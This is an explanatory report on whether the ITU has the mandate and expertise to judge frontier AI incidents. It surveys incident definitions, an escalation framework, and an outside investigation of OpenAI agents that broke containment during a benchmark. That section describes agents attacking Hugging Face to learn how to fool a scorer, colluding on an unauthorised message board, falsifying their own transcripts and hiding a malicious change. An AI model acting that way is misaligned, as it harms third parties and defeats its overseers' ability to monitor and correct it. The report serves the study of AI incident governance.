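# Does the International Telecommunication Union have the expertise to judge frontier AI safety incidents?

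## The ITU and the question of who judges AI incidents

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), based in Geneva, is the United Nations specialised agency for telecommunications and digital technology. European governments founded it in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. It now coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, writes technical standards and helps poorer countries extend their networks. It has also worked on artificial intelligence since 2017. In 2026, AI agents under test reached computer systems that their developers had not meant them to reach, and governments began to discuss who should warn other countries of such incidents and who should assess them. The ITU is one candidate because it is a UN body that already writes AI standards, but its member states have not given it the task.

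### How the ITU works

The ITU has 194 member states. Its members also include more than 1,000 companies, universities, research institutes and civil society organisations, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026).

The ITU divides its work among three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector (ITU-R) manages spectrum and orbits. The Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T) writes most of the standards, including nearly all of those on AI. The Telecommunication Development Sector (ITU-D) runs training and connectivity programmes. Each sector has a bureau of permanent staff under an elected director, and a General Secretariat serves all three. These staff, together called the secretariat, organise meetings, publish documents and run programmes, while delegates from the members write the standards.

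Only governments vote on the ITU's direction, at a Plenipotentiary Conference held every four years. The conference adopts the strategic and financial plans, elects the leadership, passes the resolutions that guide the ITU's work, and can amend its two founding treaties, the Constitution and the Convention. Companies and other non-state members attend as observers. According to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), they have no vote, generally do not chair meetings, and get few chances to speak in the main sessions. Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states governs the organisation.

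Companies have far more influence in the technical work. The ITU's technical standards, called Recommendations, begin with a written contribution in which a government, company or university proposes new work or new text to a study group. A study group is a standing committee of members' experts responsible for one field, such as security or multimedia. It divides its field into numbered Questions, and a rapporteur leads the experts who draft the text for each one. Sometimes a focus group, a temporary body that non-members may join, does preparatory work first.

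A mature draft takes one of two routes, and most technical texts take the faster one. The study group consents to the draft at a meeting, the secretariat publishes it for a four-week last call, and it becomes a Recommendation if no member sends a substantive comment. Texts with regulatory or policy implications take longer because the secretariat first consults the member states for at least three months. The study group can then approve the text only if no member state at the meeting opposes it. A Recommendation is voluntary unless a country writes it into its own law.

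This procedure suits specifications, where the aim is a text everyone can accept, but it would work much less well for findings of fact. If a study group had to agree that a particular company's safeguards had failed, the company's home government could object, and on the slower route one objection is enough to block agreement.

ITU members have used its standards process heavily for AI. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to the Council in March 2026, puts the total at over 470 AI standards and related publications, including unfinished ones. Study Group 21, on multimedia, accounts for more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. Study Group 13 works on AI in future networks, Study Group 17 on the security of AI agents, and Study Group 5 on the environmental impact of AI systems. The report describes dozens of activities, from chatbots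 for farmers to start-up competitions, but none involves receiving or investigating reports of AI incidents.

### Frontier AI, incidents and near misses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The boundary moves as models improve, so legislators have tended to set it by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

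There is less agreement on what an AI incident is. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions that regulators and public databases use and found that they differ on whether an incident requires actual harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. That harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act sets a higher bar for a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights,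 and serious harm to property or the environment. Serious incidents must be reported within two days for disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for the rest.

Neither definition includes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes both actual harms and "near harm" events. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, also includes near misses if they have become public.

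California's law falls somewhere in between. It names four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require harm: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This kind doesn't require harm, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition for its RAISE Act, an earlier version of which set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries,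 or a billion dollars in damage.

Sidhu and colleagues also raise the open questions of when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a failure that recurs in many deployments of one model counts once or many times. They point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while no widely adopted system does this for AI. An international body would have to choose a definition of an incident before it could compare reports from different countries.

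### The 2026 cases and the call for shared reports

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Outside researchers later investigated the incident. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review found that no sensitive personal data was involved. The developer Anthropic reported separately that a configuration error had given its AI systems internet access during evaluations, and that they had reached third parties' systems.

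Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that all of this happened in testing, before the systems reached customers. That makes the cases hard to fit into the legal definitions. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly count for the AI Incident Database. On a plain reading of the EU's terms, it would count only if it had seriously damaged property or infringed rights that Union law protects. It also seems to fall outside the three Californian categories that require harm. Whether it meets the deception clause would depend on what the agents did to avoid their developer's monitoring and on what the evaluation was designed to elicit, and lawyers could argue over both. Quite possibly, then, neither law would oblige a developer to report such an event. Yet Biometric Update reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI counted the intrusion among the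 clearest signs so far that people could lose control of AI systems.

Governments responded with proposals for sharing information across borders. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* alongside the UN General Assembly. Twenty-two leaders signed it, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign. Without them, a system of shared reports would depend on what other countries happened to notice or what developers chose to disclose.

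Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, with cross-border incident reporting and comparable testing methods as early steps. He named the ITU as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for verification. So although Singapore is well disposed to the ITU, it chose a different body as the model for checking facts. According to Biometric Update, the General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, to build support for a UN dialogue on AI governance in May 2027.

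### What the Doha conference decided

The ITU held its own Plenipotentiary conference between those two UN meetings, in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, with 179 member states taking part. Until then, the ITU's authority on AI rested mainly on *Resolution 214* (2022), which the previous Plenipotentiary passed in Bucharest and which was the conference's first resolution specifically on AI. *Resolution 214* is narrow. It directs the organisation, "within its mandate and core competencies", to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and information technology, and to foster networks on which AI can run. It also directs the Secretary-General to encourage the sharing of information and advice about AI in support of telecommunications, including its "opportunities and challenges". Read generously, that wording could cover a warning about a dangerous AI agent on a network, but an investigation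 of why a company's model behaved as it did would be much harder to fit.

The Doha delegates agreed on eight priorities, as IT-Online reported after the close. The one on AI has three elements:

- promoting the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies
- supporting international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient information and communication technologies
- helping developing countries build the skills and capacity to benefit from AI.

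"Secure" use goes a little beyond the wording of 2022, but the link to communication technologies remains. None of the eight priorities covers receiving incident reports, investigating incidents or rating their severity. The nearest is a commitment to emergency and disaster systems "for all hazards", which concerns communications in a disaster. The Greek outlet Infocom describes the AI decisions in much the same terms. It also reported that 158 member states had signed the Final Acts, the formal record of the conference. The opening day's agenda, as given in Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026), had no item on AI incidents either.

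These accounts are summaries, so they may omit a clause on incidents in one of the resolutions. It would be odd, though, for the ITU to gain a power to investigate AI companies and leave it out of its announcements. As of December 2026, the ITU appears to have a mandate to write AI standards and train people, but not to judge incidents.

That will not change quickly by the usual route. The assembly that steers the ITU's standards work meets in Samarkand in 2028, and the next Plenipotentiary meets in India in 2030. The Council can set up working groups in the meantime.

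Any attempt to widen the mandate would also meet resistance. Member states have argued for years over how far the ITU should go beyond telecommunications, and some want it to do more on the internet. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports open internet standards, accepts ITU studies on AI if they stay within the ITU's technical remit and do not duplicate work elsewhere, but it opposes a larger ITU mandate in cybersecurity. It has an interest in the outcome, since it defends the bodies that would lose influence. Its objection still matters because when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, that is both an AI incident and a cybersecurity incident.

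### Acting, alerting and judging

The ITU's mandate determines whether it may act on an AI incident. Member states can settle that question with a resolution, regardless of what the ITU's staff know about AI.

Passing on an alert is a practical task, for which the ITU would need a contact point in each country, a common form for reports and staff to forward them promptly. As an agency with 194 members, it has experience with most of this. It already does something similar for natural hazards, helping warnings reach people without having to forecast the hazards itself. In the UN's Early Warnings for All initiative, it has mapped where people live beyond the reach of mobile alerts, while the World Meteorological Organization leads on forecasting.

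Judging an incident means establishing what happened, what caused it, how severe it was and whether it could happen again. Lack of expertise limits the ITU here, and its own work on radio shows how much expertise matters. Its 12-member Radio Regulations Board considers appeals when countries dispute the use of frequencies. Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) describes the Board as an independent authority within the radiocommunication sector. The Board judges complaints against a treaty, the Radio Regulations, and the ITU's Constitution requires Board members to have training in radiocommunication and practical experience with frequencies. The ITU has no such treaty or board for frontier AI. A resolution could create a board, but the ITU would still have to find people qualified to sit on it.

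## What judging an AI incident involves

Who would be qualified to sit on such a board depends on what it would have to decide. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) breaks that decision into a sequence of eight criteria, each framed as a question. The criteria are drawn from the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the incident rules of older fields such as nuclear safety and public health. The paper tries them on ten real incidents but leaves open which institution should apply them.

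The aim is to find the incidents that one country cannot handle alone. An assessor who escalates an incident calls for a coordinated international response. An alert is milder: it warns others of a weakness or gets technical help to a country that lacks it. If neither is needed, the assessor discards the incident, which leaves it to national authorities and the developer. The assessor asks the questions in this order:

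1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the AI system in scope, or does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a broader pattern?
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and how severe is it?
6. Does its spread across borders call for international coordination?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others?
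8. Did a near miss or hazard reveal a risk that developers have not adequately controlled?

### From the first report to the decision

Taking an incident report requires little knowledge of AI. A trained duty officer with a form could record which model was involved, who was running it, what happened and in which country, and could ask the developer to preserve evidence. Sidhu and colleagues write that investigators later need records of how users interacted with the system, what any agents did, how the agents' permissions changed, and the company's own approvals and risk assumptions. The officer could request these records too, but interpreting them takes more expertise. Incidents also have to be detected, and a desk that relied on companies' automated monitoring would miss many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated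 monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The assessor then asks whether AI was in the causal chain, and notes how confident the answer is. Confidence is high if someone observed the AI's role, medium if that role is likely, and low if it is unclear or disputed. If the answer is yes, the incident stays in the process, even at low confidence. If the answer is no, the assessor drops the incident at medium or high confidence, but has to gather more evidence before deciding at low confidence. When a company reports its own model, the duty officer can write the answer down. Otherwise somebody has to read the chat logs, or the transcript of an agent's run, and work out whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

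Three conditions lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The first is that a model gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that a model's weights were stolen, the model would significantly help people who misused it without its safeguards, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. The third is that the developer has no confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down the system. A duty officer could ask a developer about these conditions, but checking the answers would take a specialist.

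If none of them applies, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause. The search goes back about 30 days for a shared technical cause (such as the same model or training dataset), about 60 days for a shared setting (such as companion chatbots) and about 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. The assessor adds together the harm from matching incidents and rates them as one. An officer could search a database for a model's name, but seeing that two companies' chatbots are failing in the same way takes somebody who understands model behaviour. Gomez and colleagues think a single developer can reliably match only technical causes, and that the other comparisons need a central body with incident data from many companies. An international organisation could be useful here even without deep technical knowledge, if companies sent it the data.

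Sorting harm into categories is easier. The categories come from a taxonomy maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and include physical harm, financial loss, and harm to privacy and democratic norms. The assessor rates each category on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic, and escalates the incident if any category reaches level 4 (severe) or level 5. A duty officer could rate deaths or financial losses once someone had verified the figures, but discrimination or damage to democratic norms may take an investigation to establish. The taxonomy was designed for classifying past incidents, not for making decisions while an incident is unfolding.

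Whether harm has crossed a border can be a simple matter of fact. If two countries confirm harm, the assessor escalates. The ITU could ask its member states whether harm has occurred, without needing to know how the model works.

Judging an incident is harder when the harm is still spreading but only one country has confirmed it. The assessor then has to work out how the harm can spread. Many companies may have built on the same faulty model, other people may be able to copy the harmful capability, or the harm may grow as AI systems interact. If the harm can spread across a border, the assessor escalates when containing it requires action in another country or when the spreading harm is irreversible, and otherwise issues an alert. A provider's customer list gives a fair idea of who depends on a faulty model, but the assessor needs to know what other models can do to say who could copy a capability.

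The assessor also has to ask whether the affected country can cope. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the spread of disease, 196 states report to the World Health Organization (WHO) every year on 15 capacities, measured by 35 indicators, so WHO has this information before an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues found no equivalent for AI. UN secretariats routinely collect such self-assessments from governments.

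Irreversible harm needs a more technical estimate. The framework's scale, D, runs from 0, where everything is recoverable, to 1, where nothing is. The assessor estimates it separately for four things:

- stopping the harmful process
- regaining control of the system
- restoring its technical state
- restoring society to where it was.

An incident can be contained quickly but take much longer to repair. For example, a developer may halt a model trained on poisoned data within hours and still have to retrain it from scratch. Assessors rarely know how severe an incident is at the start, so they use the worst case that fits the first reports. Permanent harm leads to escalation if it has consequences in other countries.

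For a near miss, the assessor issues an alert if the averted harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers' systems or other countries. An officer without technical training would have little basis for either prediction. Once the other questions are answered, the final choice between the three outcomes is mechanical.

### Two of the ten test cases

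Gomez and colleagues escalated five of the ten incidents they examined, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The escalated cases were a state-sponsored espionage campaign, the mass production of sexual deepfakes on X, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a related effort to seed the web with false articles meant to end up in AI training data.

The espionage case shows the criteria working well. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese-linked group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for cyberattacks. The agent did reconnaissance, searched for vulnerabilities, and stole data largely on its own, with human operators stepping in only at key points. The assessors were highly confident that AI was involved. None of the conditions for immediate escalation applied, since there was no weapon or theft of model weights and Anthropic kept control of its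 model. The assessors found no earlier pattern, but they found damage to infrastructure and privacy. They rated it severe because the campaign had compromised critical infrastructure in several countries, and they escalated the case.

An officer could have followed that path from Anthropic's report alone, but relying on that report is a weakness. Anthropic developed the model, detected the attack, investigated it and published the findings, and outside researchers could not independently verify its core claims. A body that took the report at face value would have been repeating Anthropic's judgement. To make its own, it would have needed the logs and someone who could tell how much of the attack the agent had carried out.

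The other case is an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. Indian authorities disrupted it in November 2025 after arrests in Gujarat. They seized precursor chemicals and found evidence that the suspects had scouted target sites. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence established that he had used AI. Gomez and colleagues chose the case to see what happens when a weapons plot is serious but AI's role is unknown. They discarded it at the first question because it had no confirmed link to AI.

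The researchers also tested a variant in which investigators had confirmed that a model helped with making ricin. The case would then have met the weapons condition and gone straight to escalation, so this one fact changes the outcome from no action to the strongest response. Indian investigators and OpenAI would hold the evidence for it, such as any record of what the accused asked ChatGPT, and the researchers thought law enforcement was unlikely to share it.

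Discarding the case seems to conflict with the framework's own rule that, when AI's role is unclear, the assessor should keep the case provisionally and look for more evidence. Gomez and colleagues ask whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status. These cases probably do need one, since police and intelligence services may release the least about the most dangerous cases. But someone would still have to investigate a held case. An ITU officer could ask India and OpenAI for the records, and under present rules either could refuse.

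### When definitions or data are missing

A central finding of the tests is that an escalation trigger depends on a definition of what it tests for and on the assessor's access to the data. The assessor needs the definition to measure the event, and may never learn of the event without the data.

Psychological harm is the clearest example of a missing definition. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show signs of risk such as mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. The MIT scale measures severe harm by tangible outcomes and doesn't cover emotional dependence or a distorted sense of reality well. Gomez and colleagues rate the case level 3 in their discussion of the tests but level 4 in their record of the individual results. Officers in different countries are likely to disagree too. The harm is also continuous wherever people use the product,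 so an assessor could escalate it forever or get used to it. The researchers suggest watching for unusual increases instead, as banks do with fraud.

The Russian influence campaign shows the problem with data. Gomez and colleagues treated it as a cluster of four incidents, three of which left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors connected the incidents, in some cases months or years later, after the search windows for linked incidents had closed.

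Sometimes a developer has the data but does not share it because the case falls below its own reporting threshold. OpenAI closed an account over violent activity but did not tell the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold of a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. The researchers also discarded this case in their test, because ChatGPT might have helped detect the danger but was not known to have caused the shooting.

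Standards bodies could help define AI incidents. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) assigns laws to governments and multilateral organisations, standards and assessment procedures to standards organisations, and measurement tools to researchers and industry. Agarwal and Nene found that AI incident reporting in most jurisdictions lacked legal mandates, standard categories and systematic procedures. The ITU could help write a common reporting form or list of categories, but it would still need clinicians to define severe psychological harm, and a standard would not oblige anyone to hand over data.

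### Thresholds in European and Californian law

Most reports that reached an international body would first have passed through national or regional law. The EU AI Act and SB 53 are the two most developed sets of rules for reporting incidents with general-purpose AI, according to Gomez and colleagues, and they cover different events.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between AI and harm | Direct or indirect cause | AI must materially contribute |
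| Minimum harm | One death, or "serious" harm with no number attached | One death or injury after weight theft or loss of control; for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Rights and the environment | Covered | No equivalent |
| Reportable without physical harm | Breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | A model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
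| Many small, linked incidents | Mentions patterns but gives no method for finding them | Catastrophic risk counts only a single incident |

California's numbers are easier to apply, because an officer can count 50 casualties but has to interpret the word "serious". However, SB 53 can miss grave events that fall just below a number or cause a kind of harm it does not list. The European wording can cover those events, but it is hard to apply quickly. To decide whether an AI system has breached a duty that protects fundamental rights, an assessor must know which duties apply and what would count as a breach, and then find signs of it in a company's data. This takes legal expertise as much as engineering expertise. The Code of Practice slightly lowers the standard of evidence by allowing reports when a causal link is only reasonably likely or, where someone has died, merely suspected.

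Both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, so they handle stolen model weights poorly. A developer may know within hours that someone has copied its model, but it cannot see what the thief does next, so it may never hear of the death or injury that would make the theft reportable in California. For this reason, the framework lists weight theft among its conditions for immediate escalation. If the ITU relied on reports that companies make under existing law, it would learn of some of the most dangerous incidents late or not at all.

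### Whether clear criteria can replace experts

Even if all of this is true, one could argue that the ITU does not need experts. A trained officer could reach the right decision by following good enough criteria, just as an emergency call handler can send an ambulance without being a doctor.

Public health offers support for the view that rules set in advance can reduce the need for judgment during an incident. The International Health Regulations list diseases, including smallpox and SARS, that a country must always report to the WHO, so the officer who sends the notification does not have to judge whether the outbreak is serious enough to report. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and that tools prepared in advance let states act quickly. But it also calls channels between technical experts and policymakers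 essential, so it evidently does not expect the tools to be enough.

The smallpox rule works because doctors know what smallpox looks like and laboratories can confirm it. The officer relies on an expert finding that others have already made. The conditions for immediately escalating an AI incident also depend on expert findings, but the tests behind those findings are much less settled.

For the weapons condition, suppose Indian police had handed over a chat log full of questions about ricin. An officer could see that the accused had asked about a poison and that the model had answered. But a toxicologist would have to judge whether the answers amounted to expert-level assistance, which depends on whether they were correct and went beyond what a doctor would know or could easily look up. California's law makes a similar distinction, because it does not count information from a model if that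 information is already publicly available in substantially similar form. Someone who knows the field therefore has to compare the model's output with the open literature.

Even specialists do not have a settled way of measuring this. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (July 2026) published a list of global research priorities for AI safety, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The list includes studies of how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, clear red lines for loss of control, and tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A checklist could refer to these thresholds, but experts have not yet agreed on them.

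Loss of control is just as difficult to establish from outside. In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Gomez and colleagues decided this was not a loss of control, because the agent had stayed within its environment and its developer could still intervene, and they issued an alert. They may well be right, but nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so they were assuming an unknown developer could have stopped it.

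The same question would have determined how to treat the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which happened after the framework came out. If OpenAI could not confirm that it was able to stop its agents, the criteria would have required immediate escalation, whatever the damage. If OpenAI could confirm this, the assessor would have gone on to weigh the harm and its spread. The assessor therefore needed to know what the agents were doing, when OpenAI's staff noticed, and whether they could have shut the agents down at that point. A duty officer could ask OpenAI these questions, but would need the agents' transcripts, and people able to read them, to check the answers.

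## The skills a real investigation needed

Three outside researchers read the transcripts of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings, their methods and what they may have missed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures whether frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. To judge a similar incident, the ITU would need people who could do this work, or at least check it.

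The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how their reasoning changed
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the benchmark itself contributed.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover and could remove confidential details from the published text.

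### Collecting the evidence

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The researchers also had a copy of an unauthorised message board, where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

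The researchers started with much less. During the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts and then roughly 200 more. To check whether these were enough, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could match only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

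OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the researchers already had. When the researchers repeated their check, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The check required only basic statistics, but somebody had to think of doing it. Without it, the researchers would have described the attack from a minority of the evidence.

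A developer can also overlook evidence in its own files. Anthropic found its first three cases of models breaking into real systems by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the scan missed a separate batch of affected transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while compiling material for METR. A wider search found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

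Working out the order of events also took some engineering. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for the individual actions. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by checking a clock, and estimated the times in between. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. As a further check, they asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions.

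### Using AI to read the evidence

Three people could not read all of this in six days, so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 in credits for access to OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no payment. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the researchers could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At first, the model's safety filters on cybersecurity topics interfered with the analysis, and OpenAI gave the researchers a version without the filters.

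The researchers used AI agents to search the full set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, tampering with transcripts and trying to alert people to the attack. For each kind, the agents picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then examined the results and wrote them up. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches.

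Wijk and colleagues describe how unreliable the AI agents they used in the investigation were. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent in the incident had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless-looking description, and the AI-written summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound more worrying than it was, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

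GPT-5.6 Sol also had something of a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The researchers saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They are less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler incident, but they say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

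Catching such errors takes someone who can go back to a transcript and work out what an agent was doing. An ITU officer without that ability could still commission a thousand pages of AI analysis, but would have no good way to tell which pages were wrong.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI had intended all of them to work in isolation.

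Earlier accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The difference matters for judging whether the incident could happen again. If the agents had only wanted answers, better protection for the answers might have prevented a repeat, but agents looking for clues about a scorer could search many more places.

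The benchmark contributed to the incident. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but took part anyway. The researchers found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but no agent alerted one.

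About 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, contained false entries that the agents had made themselves. The agents apparently wanted to fool a scorer that they expected to read the transcripts, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler false entries, and their tools missed some of the obvious ones. An early search for deception found none of the falsification, and a later one missed the false entries made by the agent that had started the main message board.

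Transcripts are the best evidence of what an AI agent did, but these agents could alter them. An assessor therefore has to check the transcripts against other evidence, such as the message board or the victim's own logs.

The victim's logs also provided much of the evidence about damage. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI later reported that credentials on four other platforms had been compromised. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the intrusion, because they were studying the agents' behaviour. Investigating the victim's systems is conventional computer forensics, and an international body could more easily find people to do it.

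The investigation did not establish whether OpenAI could have stopped its agents, and the decision to escalate immediately would have depended on that. The researchers had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They saw that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July and thought an outside process had probably ended them, but they did not know what it was. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models had carried out the hack. That suggests OpenAI could not have deliberately stopped the attack while it was happening, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents once it knew.

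### What a full investigation would have to answer

METR had already proposed a more thorough kind of investigation before its staff went to OpenAI. As The Decoder summarises it, investigators would need to establish what happened:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did they take active steps to deceive people?
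- Did different instances of a model collude?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

They would then need to find the cause:

- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned fixes reliably deal with the root causes?

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI answered most of the questions about what happened. It did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse, or any of the questions about causes. An assessor needs to answer those questions to say whether an incident could recur. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents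 as agents become more capable.

Answering them takes much deeper access. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use AI to search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI the researchers could not run the main model, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR also recommends ablation tests, in which engineers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. An outside body could ask for such a test, but to run one itself it would need the developer's data and a lot of computing power.

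METR's second investigation, into Anthropic's incidents, is closer to this model. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks, which can be extended, and will share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks on a separate study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, which gives some idea of how long experienced outsiders need to understand one company's work.

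A decision about escalation could not wait that long. The European and Californian laws require developers to report within days, and other governments would want advice soon afterwards. An international assessor would probably have to make a provisional judgement from a short investigation and revise it later, so it would need staff who can tell which findings are still uncertain.

Investigators also need good security, because developers give them confidential data. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a model access key from it in March, then systematically probed its public systems in May in a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR treated both as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that held incident records from several developers would be a more attractive target.

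The ITU would not be alone in lacking these skills. Common Dreams quotes two experts who argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face incident. They want a new federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and can work with specialists such as METR.

### Testing what a model can do

Some incidents require investigators to judge what a model could do, rather than what it has already done. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, other governments will want to know how much damage the thief could do with the model. The usual way to find out is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can carry out seriously harmful acts or help someone else do so.

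The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs such tests for cyberattacks. It deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. A test with every filter on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model. Testers need to disable some filters to see what the model can do without them, which matters most if someone steals the weights and can remove the safeguards. An outside body therefore needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model this way.

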